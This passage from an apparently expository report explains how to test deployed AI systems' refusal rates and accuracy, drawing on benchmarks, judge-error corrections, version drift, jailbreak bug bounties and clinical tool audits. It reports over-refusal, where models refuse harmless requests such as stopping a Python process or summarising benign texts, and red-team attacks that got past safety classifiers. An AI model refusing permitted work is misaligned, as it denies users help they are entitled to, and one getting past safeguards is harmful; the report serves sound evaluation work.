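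The experiments show that such masking can happen, but they do not measure how often it happens in commercial systems. Both models are small and open, and Kaplan induced the changes with LoRA. Kaplan did not test closed models, real provider updates or models that deliberately hide a change. Results for most doses come from a single training run, and readings of the same model on different servers varied by up to 3 points, so it is uncertain exactly where the change appears with reasoning on. The probes also looked like tests, and Kaplan could not rule out that this affected the results, although the most test-like questions showed no less change than the others.

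Chauvin and colleagues propose using log-probability tracking as a cheap first test that triggers a fuller investigation, which an instrument like Kaplan's could provide. This should work for changes to the model itself. But a separate filter that blocks only dangerous requests will probably let the test prompt "x" through both before and after the provider retrains the filter. The tracking would then miss a change in the refusal rate, so anyone relying on a claim about refusals also has to send requests that the system should refuse, even when every identity test finds no change.

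## Measuring refusals in deployed systems

To find out whether a system still refuses harmful requests, a checker has to send some and score the replies. Many replies fall somewhere between refusing and helping, and how the checker scores them can change the measured refusal rate more than a new version of the model does.

### Replies between refusing and complying

Suppose someone asks an assistant how to get into another person's email account. The table lists some possible replies and how two checkers would judge them. One checks whether the system declined, and the other checks whether the user got harmful help.

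| Reply | Did the system decline? | Did the user get harmful help? |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that" | Yes | No |
| Declines, but explains how such break-ins usually happen | Yes | Possibly |
| Explains how to recover one's own account instead | Arguably | No |
| Gives instructions too vague or wrong to use | No | No |
| Gives some of the steps, with warnings | No | Possibly |

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) grades replies to requests for help with protein design on a five-level scale: compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal (deflecting, or answering a narrower question), direct refusal, and replies with no usable content. On the most sensitive prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused directly 6.4% of the time. For the same replies, its refusal rate rises to 17.0% if indirect refusals are counted, and to 81.3% if partial compliance is also counted.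 The paper defines its main refusal rate in two ways, adding either unusable replies or indirect refusals to direct refusals. GPT-5.4 Mini's rate on these prompts is 31.0% or 42.1%, depending on the definition.

Nine of the 18 leading models in the study refused fewer than half of the most sensitive prompts and gave hedged, partial help on at least a tenth of them. Weidener and colleagues did not assess whether that help would be useful to someone planning harm. Someone with the right expertise would need to do so before anyone could tell how many of these replies are violations.

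A model may refuse a harmless request because it sounds harmful. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a user who asked Llama 2 how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). The model replied that it could not help harm any living being. Automatic scoring can also mistake other kinds of reply for refusals. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), models were asked to rate courses of action in moral dilemmas. The scoring rule flagged 121 replies from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as refusals, but 118 of them discussed the dilemma and only declined to give a numerical rating.

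### Why one refusal rate can rank systems wrongly

Weidener and colleagues wrote 141 prompts in 47 groups of three. The prompts in each group set the same task, such as designing a molecule that binds tightly to a protein, but with a different target protein. The target is a harmless human protein in one prompt and a protein from a dangerous pathogen, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, in another. In the third it is a dual-use protein, one that matters to both medicine and weapons, such as a toxin that US law restricts. In May 2026 the researchers sent each prompt five times to each of 19 models, and AI judges labelled the replies. The table shows six of the models.

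| Model | Refused, all prompts | Refused, harmless | Refused, dual-use | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 |

Youden's J is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no harmless ones scores 1, and a model that refuses both equally often scores 0. Kimi K2.6 refused the most but hardly distinguished between the two kinds of prompt, so it falls from first place to thirteenth when the models are ranked by J. Grok 4.20 rises from seventh to first.

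The overall refusal rate is therefore a poor guide, but J doesn't settle which model is best either, because it counts refusing a harmless request and answering a dual-use one as equally bad. If answering a dual-use request is more than about 1.6 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks above Grok, because it refused every dual-use prompt, though it also refused 32.3% of the harmless ones. Whether a model should refuse the dual-use prompts at all is also debatable, since they describe legitimate research.

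Weidener and colleagues therefore added 15 prompts that openly ask for help with causing harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 96.0% of these, so it may have answered the dual-use prompts because it accepted their research context. GPT-5.4 Mini, by contrast, refused 42.1% of the dual-use prompts but only 10.7% of the openly harmful ones. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because the researchers scored responses to the openly harmful prompts with a list of typical refusal phrases instead of AI judges. In a comparison of the two methods, the list missed some hedged refusals.

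The results also depend on the tasks in the test. On harmless human proteins, the four Claude models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. Adding more enzyme-design requests would raise their measured over-refusal without any change to the models.

Weidener and colleagues attribute the refusal rates to the whole path between the customer and the model, not to the models alone. Almost all the refusals from Claude models (99.8%) cited safety policy, which suggests a filter with standard replies more than case-by-case decisions by the model. In a smaller test of five models with four other system prompts, the refusal rates of the two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the three models from other companies varied by 27 to 87 points. The larger variation was mostly because one of the system prompts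 told the model to refuse when in doubt. A customer's instructions can therefore make a published refusal rate irrelevant to the customer's product.

### Over-refusal and harmful compliance across model families

Al Hasan and Biswas measured over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 models whose weights are public. They collected more than 7.1 million responses to four public test sets, and an AI judge labelled each one as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The safe compliance label keeps harmless replies from being counted as violations. They report each model's over-refusal rate and its harmful compliance rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer.

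Across the 21 models, the correlation between the rate of refusing harmless prompts and the rate of complying with harmful ones was −0.032. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.46 and 0.41, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate link. But results for individual models show that refusing more doesn't guarantee safety. On one test set, Airavata, a small model from India, refused 40.70% of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.70% of harmful ones. Qwen 2.5 7B refused only 0.80% of harmless prompts and complied with 0.16% of harmful ones. DeepSeek R1 7B refused just 0.26% of harmless prompts but complied with 29.71% of harmful ones.

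A single rate can also hide differences between groups of users. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.61% of the harmless prompts in a test set about demographic groups, but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people. A similar model refused a prompt that expressed pride in being Jewish.

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that these tendencies are stable within model families, and that one version represents its family reasonably well. If they are right, checkers could test new versions less often, but their figures only weakly support the conclusion. On the test set about demographic groups, Llama 3 8B refused 17.08% of harmless prompts, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.61%, and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B refused 1.99%. The differences between the families they compared were also not statistically significant.

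The researchers had a second AI model label the same responses to see how much the choice of judge matters. The two judges' over-refusal rates for the models were almost perfectly correlated (0.990). For harmful compliance the correlation was only 0.356, and Llama 3.1 8B's rate was 0.11% under one judge and 1.12% under the other. The labels differed mainly on replies with disclaimers or indirect help. One of the researchers then read 50 cases where the labels differed, and reportedly agreed with one judge in 47 and with the other in 41. These counts can't both be right, because the researcher could agree with only one judge in each case, so the check doesn't show which judge to trust.

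### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Violations are rare in a system that refuses well, so even a good judge can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system has a true violation rate of 1%, and the judge catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 2% of proper refusals. Out of 10,000 harmful requests, 100 lead to violations, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 proper refusals. The reported violation rate is therefore 288 in 10,000, or about 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the flags are wrong.

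*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the general formula

reported rate = *f* + (*t* − *f*) × true rate

where *t* is the share of violations that the judge catches and *f* is the share of proper refusals that it wrongly flags. Here that gives 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.01 = 0.0288. Turning the formula around recovers the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*) = (0.0288 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 0.01

A checker can also adjust the threshold instead of the reported rate. To test a claim of at most 1% violations with this judge, the checker would check whether the reported rate exceeds 2.88%. Without either correction, the betting test described earlier would usually reject this true claim within a few hundred probes.

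The correction depends on accurate estimates of *t* and *f*, which *Noisy but Valid* takes from a small set of responses with known correct labels. The same reported rate implies a true rate of about 1.6% if *f* is 1.5%, but about 0.4% if *f* is 2.5%. A checker who finds ten false flags among 500 proper refusals knows only that *f* is probably between 1.1% and 3.6%, which is far too imprecise for testing a claim of 1%. Estimating *f* to within 0.25 percentage points would take about 12,000 labelled refusals.

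It often takes less work for a person to read every flagged reply. In this example, the judge flags about 29 of 1,000 replies, and the reader confirms nine as violations. That removes the false flags, but the one violation the judge missed is still among the other 971 replies. To estimate how many violations the judge misses, someone also has to read a sample of those replies.

When a system is tested regularly, the AI judge that labels its replies can change between tests. Weidener and colleagues had to replace two of their three AI judges for the test with other system prompts, because the original judges were no longer available. One replacement labelled 58.1% of the replies it was given as having no usable content, although many of them were long technical answers. A checker who compares refusal rates over months should keep the old replies and have any new judge relabel some of them,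 because a change of judge can otherwise look like a change in the system.

### One request or one determined user

A claim of 99% refusal usually refers to single requests. As calculated earlier, someone who makes 15 independent attempts against such a system has about a 14% chance of succeeding at least once. With 100 attempts, the chance is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The same system can therefore refuse 99% of requests and still fail against 63% of people who try 100 times. To keep a user's chance of success at 1% over 100 attempts, the violation rate per request would have to be about 0.01%. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting that rate would take about 30,000 probes without a violation, compared with 300 for a rate of 1%.

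Real attempts are rarely independent. If the 1% comes from a single topic on which the system always complies, someone who keeps asking about another topic will never succeed. A user who learns from each refusal may have a chance of success well above 63%. Anyone making a claim about determined users therefore has to state how many attempts those users get and what they may change between attempts.

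Failing a system after a single successful attack also magnifies the effect of the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of proper refusals, a system that refuses all 100 attempts still has an 87% chance of at least one false flag. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds this problem in published comparisons of attacks, which usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its outputs. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after a correction for false flags. The paper recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each harmful behaviour instead of stopping at the first. But with a 2% false-flag rate, 100 proper refusals still produce two or more false flags about 60% of the time, so a person should read the flagged replies before the checker reports a violation.

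### How refusals change between versions

Weidener and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 on the same 141 prompts, counting a prompt as refused if the model refused it in most of its five attempts. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused the same prompts. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had not, and no prompt changed in the other direction. If changes in both directions were equally likely, all 23 would go the same way about once in four million times. That figure is too extreme because some prompts are related, but chance is still a very unlikely explanation. A change in method doesn't explain the result either, because the researchers tested all three versions in the same period with the same judges.

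Of the 23 new refusals, 21 were for prompts about harmless human proteins. All three versions refused every dual-use prompt, so the stricter behaviour could not improve that result. A customer who tracked only the violation rate would have seen no change, and one who tracked the overall refusal rate might have mistaken the new refusals for better safety.

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) compared an earlier and a later release of each of four model families. They used 726 prompts written by 26 professional red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Half the prompts combined text with an image. Human raters scored how harmful each reply was and marked outright refusals, producing 82,256 ratings.

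| Older and newer model | Attack success rate | Outright refusals by the newer model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | Substantially fewer |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | 9% → 19% | Substantially fewer |
| Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | Slightly fewer |
| Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | More |

Pixtral Large refused slightly less often than its predecessor, but fewer attacks on it succeeded. A checker who counted only refusals would have concluded that it had become less safe. The exact sizes of the changes between generations are uncertain, partly because different groups of raters scored each one. The paper's text also gives lower attack success rates for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 than its table does, which would make the increases for those families larger. Stricter scoring of the newer models can't explain the pattern on its own, because it would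 have raised the rates for all four families, and Pixtral's fell.

These comparisons involve models with different names, so a customer knows when to test again. But Huang found a change in behaviour under a single name, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic's documentation describes as a fixed version. The model answered two moral dilemmas about veterinary care in June 2026, but by August it was refusing them. In the later data, it refused 471 to 479 of 480 requests to rate these dilemmas when reasoning was off or set to low effort, and none of 480 when it had a fixed reasoning budget. A checker could therefore have reported a refusal rate of almost 100% or of zero, depending on the reasoning setting.

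Huang could not identify the cause and found no announcement of the change. As described earlier, Anthropic reserves the right to change the safety classifiers and request router around a fixed model. Over the same seven weeks, one measure of how the order of the options influences the model's answers roughly halved, while a related measure stayed the same to three decimal places. A checker who tracked only the second measure would have seen no change. The finding shows that a model's refusals can change even when its version stays the same, but it doesn't show how common such changes are, because Huang came across the refusals by accident while studying how the form of a question affects moral judgments.

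### Obstacles to testing a live service

Some safeguards act on a whole account instead of a single request. Suppose each harmful request has a 1% chance of success, and each blocked request has a 10% chance of getting the account banned. The chance that the user succeeds before being banned is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 0.09

so a user with one account succeeds about 9% of the time, however patient they are. With ten accounts, the chance rises to about 62%. The violation rate per request is the same in both cases, and it reveals nothing about how well the provider detects one person with many accounts. If a checker has permission to send unlimited harmful requests, the test leaves this safeguard out. Without permission, the checker may lose the account halfway through the test.

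A similar problem affects safeguards that assess a whole conversation. Starting a new conversation for each probe keeps the results independent, as the statistics require. But a single-message probe can't test whether the system notices a harmful aim that becomes clear only over several messages, or whether a user can wear down its refusals over a long exchange. The checker can test both by treating each whole conversation as one probe, which keeps the results independent but makes each observation slower and more expensive.

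Publishing the probes lets others repeat a test, but it also lets the provider fix those exact cases. This isn't necessarily dishonest, since a company should block any way past its safeguards that it learns about. After the fix, however, the old probes can't show whether slightly different requests still get through. A checker can test this by sending new variants alongside the published probes and comparing the two violation rates. Weidener and colleagues published their main prompts but withheld the 15 openly harmful ones, releasing only their hashes. Anyone who later obtains these prompts through approved channels can use the hashes to confirm that they are the originals, but other readers have to trust that a model should refuse them.

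Some claims about refusals are hard to test because a failed refusal produces illegal or dangerous material. Proving that a system will produce sexual images of children requires producing one, and in many countries making or possessing such an image is a crime. This also limits outside checks of restrictions on image generators such as Grok's. Dangerous biological instructions may be legal to collect, but storing or publishing them creates a risk. A checker can use harmless requests that should trigger the same filter, but a pass supports the claim only if the filter treats both kinds of request alike. Otherwise, the test needs a body with legal authority to handle the material, and the public has to rely on that body's report.

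Providers' terms of service often prohibit attempts to get around safeguards, so a researcher who tests those safeguards may lose access or face legal threats. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law, but companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. The policy concerns security flaws, and it is less clear whether it covers tests for harmful advice or bias.

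In a 2024 open letter, AI researchers asked companies for a "safe harbor", a promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Some researchers will not start testing if they could be sued, and a suspension can end a long series of tests at any time. If a company protects only researchers who register, it learns which accounts belong to testers, which creates the risks of special treatment described earlier. An independent body could instead approve the researchers and keep their account names secret, so that the company learns an account belongs to a tester only if it tries to suspend it.

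### Bug bounties and unclaimed rewards

A bug bounty is an offer to pay anyone who finds and reports a specified failure. To test refusals, a company might pay for a single method that gets past its safeguards on every question in a set of dangerous questions. If the offer stays open, it provides continuing adversarial testing, because participants can try new methods after each update. The offer also permits them to attempt attacks that the terms of service would normally forbid.

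A valid claim shows that the failure exists, but not how often users will run into it. The company then usually fixes the problem, which changes the configuration, so other participants' earlier failed attempts are no longer evidence about the current system.

An unclaimed reward is harder to interpret. Suppose a way past the safeguards exists, and each participant independently has a 2% chance of finding and reporting it. The reward would go unclaimed 36% of the time with 50 participants, and less than 2% of the time with 200. But nobody knows the real chance for an undiscovered failure, so the calculation can't put a limit on the risk. That chance also depends on how skilled the participants are, how long they try, and whether the reward is worth more to them than keeping or selling the method.

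In an early closed programme to test Anthropic's safety classifiers, participants spent thousands of hours looking for a single method that would get past the classifiers on all ten forbidden questions, and nobody earned the full reward. In a public demonstration in February 2025, someone found a method that worked on every question within about a week. The closed programme had provided evidence that such a method was hard to find, but it had not shown that none existed.

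What an unclaimed bounty shows about a system also depends on the bounty's rules. If only a method that works on every question earns the reward, participants may have found many that work on one question. Someone who relies on the system needs to know exactly which failure would have earned the reward, which configuration participants could test, and how many people tried for how long. Companies often require participants to keep their findings confidential, so an outsider may not know whether anyone has claimed the reward.

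## Measuring accuracy under noise in deployed systems

Accuracy is often harder to check than refusals. A checker who tests refusals chooses the requests and knows which ones the system should refuse, but the inputs that matter for accuracy come from users, scanners and microphones, and the right answers may be unknown. Accuracy also depends on how noisy the inputs are, so an accuracy claim can become false even if the system does not change.

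### Kinds of noise

Noise is anything that disturbs an input without changing what the user wants to know. Text may contain typing errors or unusual phrasing, speech may come with background sound, echo or a poor phone line, and images may be blurry or lose detail through compression. A sensor can develop a fault, and a patient record can have empty fields. Noise may still change the best answer. If the patient's age is missing, for example, the system should perhaps ask for it. Before testing, the checker therefore has to decide what counts as a correct answer to a noisy input.

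It also matters whether the noise is random or chosen by an attacker. As with refusals, an average is a poor guide to what an attacker can do. If each question has 20 common misspellings and the system answers correctly for 19 of them, a user who makes one of these errors at random gets a correct answer 95% of the time, but an attacker who can try all 20 always finds the one that fails. Neither the user's success rate nor the attacker's predicts how overall accuracy would change if more users made typing errors, because overall accuracy also depends on how common the errors are.

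Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, treat robustness as specific to a condition. For example, a developer might claim that an image classifier keeps a stated minimum accuracy when images contain random noise of a stated severity. Testing that claim provides no evidence about fog or deliberate attacks. The researchers derived 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 earlier studies. These include defining the system's boundary, the disturbances and any exclusions, and reassessing the system when its data, users, attackers or operating conditions change. In a survey of 128 practitioners, 81% of the ratings were in agreement with the requirements. The researchers added a 44th requirement, on models and services from outside suppliers, after comments from two respondents. The survey measured whether practitioners find the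 requirements relevant, and nobody has yet tested whether they improve real audits.

In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-C, an influential early benchmark for noisy images. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and compression, to a standard set of photographs at five levels of severity. Newer benchmarks use the same method on material closer to everyday use. In *Back to Basics* (2026), Tay, Ma and colleagues added disturbances to recordings of real people in four languages and tested seven speech recognition systems. The table shows the average word error rate (wrong, missing and added words divided by words spoken) in English.

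| Disturbance | Sentences read aloud | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 19.9% |
| Echo | 9.5% | 31.9% |
| Distant microphone | 15.8% | 26.0% |
| Landline or internet phone | 10.4% | 20.5% |
| Older mobile phone | 5.2% | 22.9% |
| Short bursts of noise between stretches of speech | 6.7% | 87.6% |
| Distortion from excessive volume | 15.6% | 30.6% |

The bursts of noise had little effect on sentences read aloud but made the transcripts of conversations nearly useless. A seller who tested only read sentences could honestly report good accuracy with this noise, but the result would badly mislead a call centre. The error rate also counts all words equally. If a user says "delete" and a voice assistant transcribes "delete all", that counts as only one added word, but the user may lose every file.

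Some benchmarks combine several difficulties. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) tests 40 models on speech with accents, emotion and realistic background noise. A combined test better reflects everyday performance, but it makes the cause of an error harder to identify. The type of background sound also matters. In *WildSpeech-Bench* (2025), other people's voices harmed performance more than natural noise did.

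Results from clinical use also vary widely. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of studies in healthcare, reports word error rates from 7.4% in general dictation to 97–98% in nursing documentation. These studies tested different systems, so the range doesn't measure the effect of noise alone.

### When the inputs change and the model does not

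Suppose a model is right on 95% of clean inputs and 80% of noisy ones. If a tenth of its inputs are noisy, its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 93.5%

If four tenths are noisy, it is

0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 80% = 89%

A claim of at least 93% accuracy would be true in the first case and false in the second. It would become false once more than about 13% of inputs were noisy. Tests for changes to the model would find nothing, because the model is the same.

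A stable average can also hide a real decline. If the model's accuracy on noisy inputs fell from 80% to 65% while those inputs fell from 10% to 5% of the total, its overall accuracy would still be 93.5%. To avoid both mistakes, a checker can measure accuracy on clean and noisy inputs separately and track how common each is.

In *Motion artifacts and image quality in stroke MRI*, Krag, Müller and colleagues (2025) measured how patient movement affected the accuracy of a commercial AI tool that looks for signs of stroke and other conditions on brain scans. They studied 775 patients with suspected stroke at a Danish hospital and compared the tool's results with an expert's. In 57 scans (7.4%), the patient had moved enough to distort the image. The tool's accuracy in detecting bleeding was 66.7% on these scans, compared with 88.2% on the rest. Radiologists' accuracy fell less, from 99.7% to 93.0%.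 For blocked vessels and tumours, the tool's accuracy was only three to four points lower on distorted scans, a difference that could be due to chance.

Overall, the tool was right about bleeding in 86.6% of scans. If 30% of scans were distorted, and its accuracy on distorted and undistorted scans stayed the same, this would fall to about 82%. Some hospitals could have that many distorted scans, since *AI in motion* reports that motion affects up to a third of clinical MRI sequences, the separate series of images that make up a scan.

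The size of the effect is uncertain, however. Patients who moved were 78 on average, compared with 67 for the others, and the tool is designed for patients up to 75, so age may explain part of the gap. Only 12 patients had bleeding, so the lower accuracy reflects mostly false alarms and shows little about how many bleeds the tool misses. The share of scans with motion artifacts ranged from 11% to 25% depending on the reader, and the study counted a scan only if both of its readers agreed. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* found no significant effect of image artifacts on another stroke tool, but it had only 17 affected stroke cases and could easily have missed an effect.

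Reporting sensitivity and specificity instead of overall accuracy only partly solves the problem. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool correctly leaves unflagged. Neither depends on how common the condition is, but specificity depends on what the other people have. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a classifier mistakes a quarter of class C for class A but never mistakes class B for A. If B and C are equally common, its specificity for A is 87.5%. If C becomes three times as common as B, specificity falls to 81.25%, although the classifier hasn't changed. A hospital's tool could lose specificity in the same way if the hospital starts to see more patients whose scans merely resemble a bleed.

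### Correct answers that come late or never

All these calculations require the correct answer, or label, for each input. In everyday use, labels may take months or years to arrive. A bank that uses AI to predict whether borrowers will repay has to wait until each loan is repaid or defaults, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates a mental-health classifier that gradually gets worse, with an alarm that sounds if precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, falls by more than 5%. The alarm sounded soon after the decline began when labels were immediate, but never sounded during the simulation when labels were delayed by months to years, as is realistic for mental-health outcomes. Watching the inputs for unusual patterns didn't help. This check tested 22 features at every step, so some alarms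 went off by chance before the decline, and later alarms did not track the size of the decline.

If the provider replaces the model every few months, labels that take a year to arrive will apply to a model no longer in use. They can still help the checker judge the accuracy of the provider's past claims, but not of its claims about the current model.

Using AI can also remove a source of labels. Hospitals often compare an AI tool's findings with radiologists' reports. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that this is no longer possible once the AI reports normal X-rays without a radiologist. The paper suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI classifies as normal.

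### Labelling a sample and planting known cases

Labelling a random sample of real inputs is the most direct remedy. It requires a sample that is truly random, people who can determine the right answer, and enough cases. Enough cases are hard to collect when the system looks for something rare.

Ambrogio, Verdon and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, tested a tool from the Israeli company Aidoc on 5,042 scans from a London hospital group. The tool looks for pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the arteries of the lungs) on scans ordered for other reasons. Radiologists reviewed all 93 scans that the tool flagged and confirmed 81 embolisms. They also reviewed 106 usable scans from a random selection of those it had not flagged, and found three more. The paper reports a sensitivity of 96.4%, or 81 of the 84 embolisms found. The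 calculation counts every unreviewed scan as free of embolisms.

Since the unflagged scans came from a random sample, the usual estimate would be

sensitivity = confirmed / (confirmed + unflagged × missed / reviewed)

Three missed embolisms in 106 scans suggest about 140 among the roughly 4,900 unflagged scans, for a sensitivity of about 37%. That may well be too low, because three cases are very few and the estimate implies a higher rate of embolism than most studies find. But even at the favourable end of the 95% confidence interval, the tool would have missed about 29 embolisms, for a sensitivity of 74%. The figure of 96.4% assumes that the tool missed no embolisms in the unflagged scans outside the sample, which the sample's results contradict.

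A checker can also plant inputs with known answers among the real ones. Every week, a hospital could send old scans with confirmed diagnoses through its usual system, including as many rare cases as it wants, and get results the same day. This works only if the planted scans resemble current ones and the developer hasn't trained the tool on them. The hospital also has to make sure that no planted scan leads to treatment for a real patient.

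### Adding noise and comparing answers

A checker who already has labelled inputs can create many more tests with little extra work by adding noise to them. For *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues*, Moser, Stanic and Sariyar (2025) combined 99 artificial dialogues with four kinds of noise, such as traffic and the inside of an ambulance, at five volumes each. They tested six speech recognition systems on the resulting 1,980 recordings.

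The method assumes that the added noise resembles real noise and leaves the right answer unchanged. Tay and colleagues used real recordings of speech because artificial voices lack hesitations and unclear pronunciation, and can make failure rates look much too low. Even real speech recorded in a quiet room can differ from speech in a noisy one, since people tend to speak louder when there is noise around them.

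Comparing a system's answers before and after adding noise requires fewer labels. Suppose a checker knows that a system is right on 95% of a set of clean inputs, each with one correct answer, and finds that noise changes 10% of its answers. Its accuracy on the noisy versions must then be between 85% and 95%. It is 85% if all the changed answers were right before, and 95% if half the changes correct the 5% that were wrong and the other half make right answers wrong. If the checker doesn't know the accuracy on clean inputs, the comparison measures only consistency, and a system that gives the same wrong answer every time would look perfectly robust.

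With free text, two answers can differ in wording but mean the same. The 2025 hypothesis-testing framework from Rauba and colleagues therefore compares meanings. It applies the sampling test described earlier to an original prompt and a changed one, using another model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. *P*₀ is the distribution of similarities between pairs of answers to the original prompt, and *P*₁ is the distribution for pairs with one answer to each prompt. The effect of the change is the difference between these distributions:

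ω = ½ *D*(*P*₀ ‖ *M*) + ½ *D*(*P*₁ ‖ *M*)

Here *M* is the average of the two distributions, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. If *c* of *B* random shuffles of the answers produce an ω at least as large as the observed one, the *p*-value is (1 + *c*)/(1 + *B*).

In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues asked models a medical question and told them to play a role. None of four medical roles, such as doctor or nurse, significantly changed the answers of GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Of four unrelated roles, such as comedian, two significantly changed GPT-4's answers and three changed GPT-3.5's. Gemma 2 9B's answers, by contrast, changed significantly for three of the medical roles and none of the unrelated ones. The researchers conclude that smaller models are less robust, although the small Llama 3.1 8B behaved much like GPT-3.5.

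A second experiment used descriptions of heart patients. Some changes to a description, such as a different name, should not affect the advice, while others, such as a higher cholesterol level, should. A checker can often tell whether an answer should change without knowing the right answer. Including changes that should affect the answer also catches a system that ignores its input, which would pass any test that only checked for consistency. Phi-3 did best when the researchers allowed a false alarm rate of 1%, and Mistral 7B did best at 5%. The models tested are all older ones, and the researchers describe their work as mainly conceptual.

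### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods estimate a system's current accuracy without new labels. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes importance weighting, which gives older labelled cases more weight if they resemble current inputs. In the earlier example, last year's labelled data shows that the model was right on 95% of clean inputs and 80% of noisy ones. If 40% of this year's inputs are noisy, the estimate is 89%.

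Such methods usually assume that only the mix of inputs has changed, and that a given input still has the same right answer. The weights must also account for every difference between inputs that affects accuracy. If this year's noise is of a new kind that cuts accuracy on noisy inputs to 65%, the true overall accuracy is 83%, but a checker who distinguishes only clean from noisy inputs will still estimate 89%.

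*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) tests a method for estimating a detector's error rate that uses the mix of classes in the training data as its reference. Most estimates were within ten percentage points of the true value. That may be enough to notice that a detector has stopped working, but not to distinguish 95% accuracy from 89%.

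Other methods estimate accuracy from the system's own confidence. If a system is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, and the same match holds at other confidence levels, its average confidence equals its accuracy. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, an August 2026 audit by Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, found that confidence far exceeded accuracy in a widely used language model. The model, which Apple lets app developers use on its devices, has about 3 billion parameters. Its average stated confidence on factual questions was 98.8%, but of 3,019 short answers that it gave with high confidence, only 858 (28%) were correct.

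The confidence scores didn't help identify the wrong answers either. Their AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Three other small models scored between 0.47 and 0.52, so the problem isn't specific to Apple. The researchers also trained a classifier on 15 features that a user can see, such as an answer's length and how cautiously it is worded. Its AUROC was only 0.55, so users had almost no way to tell when an answer was wrong.

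The audit also included 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist. The model gave a confident, made-up answer to 69% of them, compared with 7% to 26% for the other models. Yet it refused to summarise 57 of 310 harmless texts, while the others refused none. Switching on Apple's more permissive setting made no real difference.

Pandey and colleagues got better results by asking each question five times and withholding the result if the answers disagreed too much. On a test with 103 factual questions, this reduced wrong answers from 59 to 5. But it also reduced right answers from 44 to 24, because the model often disagreed with itself even when its first answer was correct. The five remaining errors show that agreement is an imperfect substitute for labels, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

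Some of Apple's published results are for specialised versions of the model, for tasks such as summarising, that outside developers can't use. These figures may be accurate, but they don't describe what a developer can put into an app. The audit has a similar weakness. Its results can't be tied to a specific version of the system, because the researchers did not record the model build or the operating system version.

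### Claimed and observed accuracy in a Dublin hospital

*Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* (O'Herlihy, Gorman and colleagues, 2026) reports on Aidoc's embolism tool in everyday use at a large Dublin hospital, which introduced it in February 2023. The study covers all eligible scans from September to December of that year. For comparison, Aidoc's own test results appear in the summary of the tool's US clearance in April 2022, which Innolitics reproduces on its web page *BriefCase*.

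| | Test for US clearance | Dublin hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Scans analysed | 159 | 4,344 of 5,523 eligible |
| Share of scans with an embolism | 49% | 0.6% |
| Sensitivity | 89.7% (70 of 78) | 65.6% (21 of 32) |
| Specificity | 90.1% | 99.9% |

Sensitivity in Dublin was 24 percentage points lower than in the company's test. The Dublin sample included only 32 embolisms, so the true sensitivity there could be anywhere from about 47% to 81%, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The hospital also used the tool on scans that showed only part of the chest, but these don't explain the gap, because sensitivity was higher on them (77.7%) than on scans of the whole chest (60.1%).

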